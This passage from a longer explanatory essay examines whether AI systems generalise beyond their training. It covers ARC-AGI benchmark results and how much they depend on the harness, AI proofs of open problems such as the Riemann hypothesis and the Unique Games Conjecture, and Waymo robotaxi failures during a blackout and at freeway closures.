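Whether a case is a problem of range or of combination depends partly on how the learner represents it. Sixty millimetres of rain is far out of range for a forecaster that knows only Dubai's records, but for one that has learned how such storms work across the Northern Hemisphere, it is a familiar kind of storm in a new place. Similarly, a nine-step problem is out of range for a network that has practised on three steps and has to answer at once. If the network writes down the current state after every step, the same problem becomes nine fairly familiar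 steps. Designers can therefore sometimes turn a problem of range into one of combination, which is easier, by changing what the network writes down or by giving it more varied data. This would not have helped the networks trained without strong cyclones, because no tropical storm in their data behaved like a Category 5.

Most of these experiments do not test whether a network can infer a new rule from a few observations. An exception is Lake and Baroni's 2023 study, in which networks and people had to work out the meanings of invented words from a handful of examples, then follow new instructions that used those words. The networks had been trained on many similar tasks, however, so the rules were new but of a familiar kind. *EsoLang-Bench* uses less familiar rules but supplies them in the documentation. The model mainly has to apply them, so failing is closer to a failure of deduction than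 of induction. Puzzles such as ARC-AGI are designed to test whether a model can infer the rules themselves.

### From small networks to frontier models

Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to three billion parameters from scratch and saw much the same failures at every size. A bigger network therefore doesn't automatically solve the problem, but all of these networks were trained on the same narrow puzzles. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are trained on far more varied data. The team found that a very small share of relevant examples was enough to fix failures on a missing combination, and a frontier model's training data will often include such a share by accident. Such failures should therefore be much rarer in frontier models on everyday tasks.

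These weaknesses can persist in larger models with broad earlier training. When the researchers trained two such models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, further on the puzzles, both showed similar weaknesses. The result is a warning for companies that adapt a general model to a narrow task with narrow data, but it is weaker evidence about a general model used as it is. The theory of Liang and colleagues also leaves out two kinds of method that frontier models rely on heavily: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and methods that search among many attempts at an answer.

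The small experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a frontier model will fail, but they are more useful for deciding where to look for failures. A tester could vary the length of a problem while keeping its steps familiar, or pair two operations that seldom occur together, and in both cases check the intermediate work as well as the answer.

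## Can AI agents work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment?

The ARC-AGI tests are built to make a player work out new rules for itself. François Chollet designed the first one in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, has since added two more. The newest is a set of small video games without instructions. The best score on it rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November, but it is less clear how much of this rise comes from generalisation rather than practice on similar games.

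### Puzzles with a hidden rule

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The player has to work out the rule by induction, then apply it to a new grid by deduction. For example, the first grids might contain blue outlines and the second grids the same outlines filled with yellow.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the design. Every puzzle has its own rule, so recalling earlier answers does not help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning. Solving the puzzles takes only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. Many odd rules would also fit the examples, so a player needs an inductive bias much like the puzzle writers'.

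The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

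### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, which coloured patches are objects, or what counts as winning. After each move it sees the new grid, which doesn't change until it moves again. When it reaches the goal, the next level begins. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, while later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

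The player therefore has to collect its own examples. This is harder than studying pairs that someone else has chosen, but pressing a key is an intervention, so the player can find out what causes what, which it could not always do by watching.

The designers also wanted each game to differ from the others. To check this, they looked for a single program that could solve two games and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

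Scores depend on how many actions the player uses. If the median person who finished a level needed h actions and the AI agent needed a, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating people. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, while an agent that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions scores only 25%. A low score can therefore mean either slow learning or none.

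When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The foundation kept only games that met this threshold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the annual contest. These hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanisms.

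### Early failures

At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and the models' written reasoning, and finds three common patterns of failure.

Most often, a model discovered what an action did but did not use that knowledge in a plan. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Opus had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and had seen what the paint key did by its sixth, but it never combined the two.

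The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. An analogy can be a good source of hypotheses, but these models kept acting on the analogy when the game did not support it.

Models sometimes won a level without working out the game's rules. Opus cleared the first level of one game in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That theory was good enough to win the first level, but the second required pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

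Opus settled on a theory too early. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the right one, but then failed to act on it.

### What the harness changes

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and keeps the model's visible replies between moves. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games with this harness. OpenAI looked into why and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

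OpenAI then kept the private reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it. With no change to the model, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Some of the failures ARC Prize diagnosed in May may therefore have been failures of memory as much as of induction, because a player that has lost its reasoning from move 4 will have trouble connecting it with what happens at move 6.

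In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both the standard harness and a "provider adapter" that uses the company's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on 55 hidden games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
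| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the standard harness. Oddly, Astra did twice as well there with no private reasoning as with a little, possibly because it then reasoned in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

The gap persisted in newer models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter in November but 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, but its best listed score, 97.7%, is below GPT-6.2's.

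The adapter scores seem more relevant to whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules, because the people in the human tests could remember their own thoughts, and so can an AI agent in ordinary use. The standard scores are still useful because they measure whether a model can write notes good enough to continue from. An agent needs this skill when a job is too long for its memory or when it hands the work to another agent. The adapter also makes it harder to study how the model learned, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning it preserves.

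A harness can do much more than preserve memory, in which case its designer may have done some of the induction. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

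Later harnesses worked across many more games. *Twin* (2026) reports that an AI model's result in an ordinary coding harness rose from 61.1% to 93.3% when it also had to build and check a model of each game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program. The newest models hardly need such help on the public games. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) found that these models averaged at least 98.68 in every set-up, so the set-ups now differ mainly in the number of actions and the cost. But the public games are the easier ones, and as *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) points out, only hidden games can directly test how well an approach generalises.

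### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they grasp how a game works. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. Random trial and error would take far more actions, so Astra's low action count is good evidence that it inferred the rules from a few observations.

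The result is weaker evidence that Astra learns more efficiently than people in general. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they made, so they had little reason to stop and think before each move. Astra's run at maximum effort was also expensive, at $17,332 or about $315 per game, while the testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

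Astra's notes give some idea of what it had learned. It invented a shorthand for each game to record objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered plan for changing the lengths of mechanisms that Astra identified by their colour numbers. Other notes listed each control's coordinates and effect.

In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a route, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened. Opus had no such check in May, when it carried a mistaken rule from one level into the next.

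### Contest systems and small models

Entries to the annual contest run on limited hardware without internet access, so they cannot call a large commercial model. The organisers keep the final puzzles private. Faisal reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but that track's grand prize remains unclaimed.

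An agent can now learn a good deal without changing its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a top-ranked agent built on an open language model. It tests its hypotheses about a game with short sequences of moves, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. However, one of the selected entries used weights that had already gone through extra reinforcement learning.

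At the other extreme, Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. An earlier project helps explain how a small model can do this. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the practice puzzles and on the example pairs of the test puzzles, with the answers hidden. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their system searches for programs that compress the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each.

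So a learner can work out a fair number of these rules from a few examples without being trained on text from the web. The small systems do well on grid puzzles but can't do most other things, so a high score on the puzzles doesn't by itself show that a system has broader abilities.

### Generalisation or practice?

The case for scepticism is strongest for the first two tests, and much of it comes from the foundation itself. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it presented the puzzles as numbers, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the puzzles' colour code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC-AGI material.

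The paper also describes how a company could train for the test without seeing the hidden puzzles. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks its solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked, and the company repeats this for millions of puzzles. Most hidden puzzles will then be fairly similar to at least one the model has practised on, so even though the model has never seen them, they come from roughly its training distribution. The foundation believes something like this happened with both tests, by accident or on purpose. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) had taken a similarly sceptical view.

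The foundation tried to prevent a repeat by making the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. It also keeps systems built specially for the games off its official leaderboard. But it cannot inspect a company's training data, and a company could produce thousands of games of its own. Testing a commercial model also requires sending the semi-private games through the company's interface, which carries a small risk of a leak.

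The memory results are evidence against the idea that Astra simply recognised the games. If it had already known the solutions, it could have recalled them at every move, and losing its earlier reasoning would have done little harm. At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 percentage points lower without that reasoning, so it was probably learning much of what it needed during play. The results don't rule out that practice helped, though. Training on many similar games could have taught Astra a good routine for exploring a new one, and OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available.

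Models that do well on the older puzzles do not always do well on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, is listed at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 is similar, at 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82%. The ARC Prize table does not give the harness for each score, so memory may again be part of the reason. Still, the leading models needed more than skill at finding rules in grids to solve the games.

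In April, the foundation argued that language models could reason well only in domains that their training had covered. Astra's result is hard to reconcile with that claim unless its training covered such games. Most plausibly, Astra worked out the rules of each hidden game as it played, after training that had made it good at games of roughly this sort. Chollet's stricter standard is that a situation should be new to the developers as well. By that standard, the individual games were new in September but the format was not. People also come to a new game with years of experience of other games, so some preparation doesn't disqualify a learner. But Astra's preparation makes its result a poor guide to how it would do in a kind of environment that nobody had prepared it for.

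### Familiar objects with altered rules

ARC-AGI-3 avoids anything a player might recognise. An earlier test, *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024), kept familiar objects but changed how they behave. It was based on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. *Mars* altered the terrain, the conditions for survival, or the materials and tools needed for each task. Mining stone might yield diamonds, making a table might require two diamonds, cows might attack, and lava might be harmless. A program checked that every world was still playable, so that, for example, a player never needed a wooden pickaxe to get its first wood.

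Altered versions of the game Crafter test whether a learner can abandon a rule that has always worked before. Knowing that cows are food helps in ordinary Crafter but is dangerous in a world where cows attack. Agents built on GPT-4 did worse in the altered worlds than in the ordinary game, and how much worse depended on which rules had changed and how many. Tang and colleagues got better results from an agent that had to stop after each subgoal, write down the rules its recent experience suggested, and store them for later.

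Memory limits also complicate these results. Two of the other GPT-4 agents could see only their last ten steps or a few thousand tokens of history, so they may have lost the evidence for a new rule before they could use it. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so its scores are weak evidence of how those models would do on Mars. Mars's design is still useful. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games and compared them with AI agents. Liu, Warrier and colleagues recommend new tests that challenge familiar assumptions and require a player to accumulate evidence, because well-equipped models now do almost perfectly on those games.

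### Closed and predictable games

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of human-level general intelligence. It notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Induction is much easier in a deterministic game. If pressing a key turns an object once, it will do so every time the game is in the same state, so the player only has to work out what happens in other states. If the key worked only 80% of the time, it would still work three times in a row in 51% of cases, and a player would need 14 successes in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. A doctor comparing treatments for an unknown infection has this problem with every patient, and also cannot undo a treatment once it has been given.

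Fixed goals also help. A player has to discover what counts as winning, but the start of the next level confirms it. A household robot may never get a signal that it has misinterpreted what its owner wanted.

The next test may not address these gaps. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. A noisy environment where mistakes have serious consequences would test a different ability, one that matters more for coping with the unexpected.

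## Do AI proofs of open problems go beyond the training data?

When GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games well, sceptics could suspect that OpenAI had trained it on similar ones. Open problems in mathematics remove part of that doubt, because nobody had a solution that a company could have put in the training data. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

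A solution can be absent from the training data and still lie close to it. The product of two random ten-digit numbers is almost certainly absent, but a pocket calculator can compute it. AI proofs of open problems are strong evidence of generalisation only if their methods depart from those already in the literature.

### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which you colour the points of a network, and each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, finding it is easy, because the colour of one point fixes the colours of its neighbours, and so on through the network. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where the best colouring satisfies almost all the rules from puzzles where even the best colouring satisfies almost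 none. This means that a fast method for doing so would also solve a huge range of problems that most experts think have no fast method. If he is right, then for many optimisation problems it is also NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one.

OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, along with more than 370 other results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area usually write each possible answer in a redundant code, so that a test reading only a few bits can catch most false answers. The well-known long code records a colour by answering every possible yes-or-no question about it, which takes 256 bits if there are eight colours. Moshkovitz found that the AI proof used "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction,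 rather than the long code or the more compact short code.

Her judgement is good evidence of novelty, because she knows the existing codes well. But it was a first impression, sent by text message when hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs. The code was new but filled a familiar role, since people in the field normally approach such proofs by pairing a code with a test. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code. People were also making progress. Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

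### Fifty years of number theory

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x above 1 had a chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to any number n is never much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

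On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It adapts Sergei Stepanov's method for an easier counterpart of the hypothesis, with functions in place of whole numbers. The method counts how many times a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from a simplified case and guided the work to a similar setting for the full problem. Based on the simplified case, he and Claude tried to imitate the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, an existing construction. Claude then suggested making the chain about √X steps long for numbers up to X, a length that astonished Alpöge.

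The proof has a surprising central idea, but much of it is made of known parts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A person also contributed more to it than to OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the proof seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, though he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Unique Games proof is therefore better evidence of what a model can do by itself.

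Specialists cannot yet say much more about what is new in the proof. One told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline seemed insane and that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Five days after the announcement, Claude and researchers at Anthropic rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, which should make the ideas easier to find.

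### Uncredited foundations in Yang–Mills theory

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that physicists now use to describe the strong nuclear force. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by five experts, who confirmed the result but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

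This matters for judging novelty as well as for fairness. A reader who doesn't know the earlier work will think its ideas are the model's own. People can therefore overestimate how new an AI proof is at first, especially when few have read it.

### Generalisation or recombination?

Those who see these proofs as generalisation in the full sense can point out that the problems meet Chollet's stricter standard, which requires a situation to be new to the developers as well as to the system. The developers did not know the answers and, in most cases, could not have helped to find them. Experts who knew the relevant literature had failed for decades, so looking up an old proof and lightly adapting it would not have been enough. At least one of the main tools in the Unique Games proof also appears to be new.

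Sceptics reply that the models recombine known techniques inside fixed axioms, but working from fixed axioms doesn't rule out originality. Rubinstein checked the Riemann proof and found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, but human proofs also start from axioms and proceed by permitted steps.

The part about known techniques is more serious. A model has read far more mathematics than any one person, so it may find a combination of techniques that people missed only because no expert knew both. The first famous AI result of 2026 looks like such a combination. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the counterexample innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and adds that people substantially improved on it within weeks.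 The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". He still thought no human should get credit for the solution, which seems right, since finding the combination was the difficult part.

Researchers could test the two views by copying the experiment with withheld cyclones. They would train a model on everything except one mathematical technique and the work that depends on it, then give it problems that people had solved with that technique. If the model reinvented the technique, recombination would be a poor description of what it did. If it solved only the problems that can be solved with the remaining techniques, the sceptics would have a strong case. The experiment would be expensive, and removing every trace of an influential idea from the training data would be hard.

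Mathematicians can get weaker evidence with less work by tracing where the parts of a proof came from. Rubinstein's guide already lists the published results that the Riemann proof uses. A key lemma that didn't derive from any published result would be evidence of novelty, particularly if people went on to use it for other problems. The earlier proof of a weaker result, covered in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), could be a good place to start because human experts have already unpacked it.

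Failures would be informative too, but companies mostly publish successes. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that when OpenAI announced the ten solutions in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. A full list would let mathematicians check whether the models fail mainly on problems that seem to need a new idea. Without one, the successes could be famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis weakens this objection because people had named it in advance as the great test. This is a good answer to the worry about cherry-picking, but it doesn't settle whether AI proofs only recombine known mathematics. A problem can defeat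 people for 150 years because solving it takes an enormous amount of known mathematics.

For now, recombination describes the unit-distance result well and fits much of what specialists have said about the Riemann proof, but it fits the new code in the Unique Games proof less well. Recombination is still a form of generalisation, and these combinations are far harder than "jump twice". People posed all of these problems, so the proofs don't show whether a model can invent a new field or decide which questions are worth asking.

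### Unfamiliar territory with fixed rules

Mathematics lacks many of the difficulties that make other unfamiliar situations dangerous. Concept shift cannot occur, because the relation between a question and its right answer never changes. A lemma that a model has proved, for example, will remain true.

A computer can also check each step exactly, which makes very long proofs possible. If a model made errors at random, averaging one per million lines, the chance that 17 million lines contained no error would be about one in 24 million. With a checker, the model can find and repair each error before building on it. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions: the formal statement has to be the right one, the code has to compile, it has to prove that exact statement, and the proof has to be valid. Several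 independent checkers accepted the proof. On the day Alpöge announced it, Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

Failed attempts waste only computing time. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it. A doctor facing an unknown infection cannot try thousands of treatments to find one that works.

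Even within mathematics, the checker can confirm only that a theorem follows, not that it means what was claimed in its announcement. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered for Yang–Mills was a bit too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had to devise stronger tests, which the work then passed. The AI papers are also much worse in ways that no program checks. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant.

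### Induction in a deductive subject

Finding a proof takes induction, although the finished proof is pure deduction. Even if each of the 76,000 lines in the short version of the Riemann proof had only two options, there would be 2^76,000 candidates, a number with almost 23,000 digits. No computer can go through them all, so a prover has to judge which steps are promising from what worked in other proofs.

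Guessing what to prove also takes induction. Riemann called his hypothesis very probable in 1859 and set aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts. Lemmas often start as guesses too, based on a pattern in small cases or a similarity to a solved problem. Alpöge and Claude moved from a toy case to whole numbers because of such a similarity. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), some AI systems now formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with little human help.

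Such guesses can be badly wrong. Except for the very smallest numbers, the logarithmic estimate exceeds the number of primes everywhere anyone has computed both, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it falls below it at some larger number. In mathematics, a false guess wastes time but cannot get into a checked proof. People in other fields also pair fallible proposers with strict checkers for this reason.

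The proofs therefore support the case for induction even in a setting that strongly favours deduction. The axioms determine which of these statements follow from them, so the machine needs no new premises about the world, but it still needs induction to find the proof in a reasonable time.

### Judging research without a checker

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitely test. Much of ordinary judgement cannot be tested that way. For example, a researcher choosing between two projects cannot check the choice with a program, and may not find out for years whether it was right.

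*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of choice by giving a model 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair experts preferred. In August the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), and two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The Unique Games and Riemann proofs came in the same few months, so models can evidently get much better at proving theorems without getting better at judging research.

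However, the test has only 92 pairs, and someone who tossed a coin for each would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best score from August is at the edge of that range, and the November results don't show that models have become worse. The gap between the models and the human estimate is much larger than this uncertainty.

*TASTE* also measures agreement with experts rather than correctness. If people match the labels only about 77% of the time, some of the labels probably reflect personal taste, and a proposal that experts disliked might have led to better research. A low score does not show that a model would do poor research if it could test its own ideas. The contrast with mathematics also does not isolate the effect of a checker, because the subject differs too. A closer comparison would be to ask models which of two untried proof strategies mathematicians find more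 promising.

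## How do self-driving cars and robots handle events they were not prepared for?

Unlike a program searching for a proof, a self-driving car gets only one attempt at each junction, and there are other people on the road. The best-documented failures are those of Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports.

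### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on many main roads. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at junctions, and some blocked emergency vehicles. The mayor asked Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, after tow-truck operators had spent hours removing stranded cars.

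The cars did have a rule for this situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Occasionally, though, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm its choice. The worker sends advice but does not steer the car, which then normally proceeds. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited in streets that were already jammed.

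Outside experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that communications might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the system for handling requests might have been overwhelmed. Waymo's account supports the last explanation.

A simple model shows how suddenly such a system can jam. Let N be the number of cars, T the average time a car drives between requests, and μ the number of requests the staff can answer per minute. If the staff are fully busy and each car waits R minutes for an answer, the cars make N/(T + R) requests per minute, which must equal μ. The wait is therefore

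R = N/μ − T

Waymo has not published the figures, so suppose there are 1,000 cars and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks once every 100 minutes, or about 10 requests a minute across the fleet. If the requests are independent, the chance of getting more than 40 in a given minute is less than one in a trillion, so the staffing looks excessive. In a blackout, each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving. The formula then gives a wait of 1,000/40 − 10 = 15 minutes. Each car spends 15 of every 25 minutes waiting, so about 600 of the 1,000 cars are stopped at any moment.

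The estimate for an ordinary day fails because it assumes that doubtful cases arrive one at a time. In a blackout, every car in the area has reason to request confirmation at the same time. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a jam is fiftieth in the queue for advice, answering the first 49 requests may not get any cars moving. He suspects that this is hard to fix if the system treats each car as independent.

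Brachman and Levesque's imaginary car could not work out what to do at a light stuck on red, whereas the real cars mostly could but were waiting for permission. Waymo's main remedy is to tell the cars about regional outages so that they cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. A fleet could in principle infer a blackout by abduction from dozens of dead lights seen within a few minutes, but a message from the control room gives the cars the same information without any inference.

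The power outage was foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that "this is not an edge case", since California loses power all the time. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, but not for so many at once.

### Closed freeway lanes

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo lists 13 times its cars entered freeway construction zones. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles. In the US, a company files a recall even if the repair is only a software update to cars it owns. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

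Waymo says the May entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. By 29 June all the driverless cars had an update intended to correct both faults and to slow the cars down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to help more if a car entered one.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that a new filing, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous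 vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, which may or may not be the same event.)

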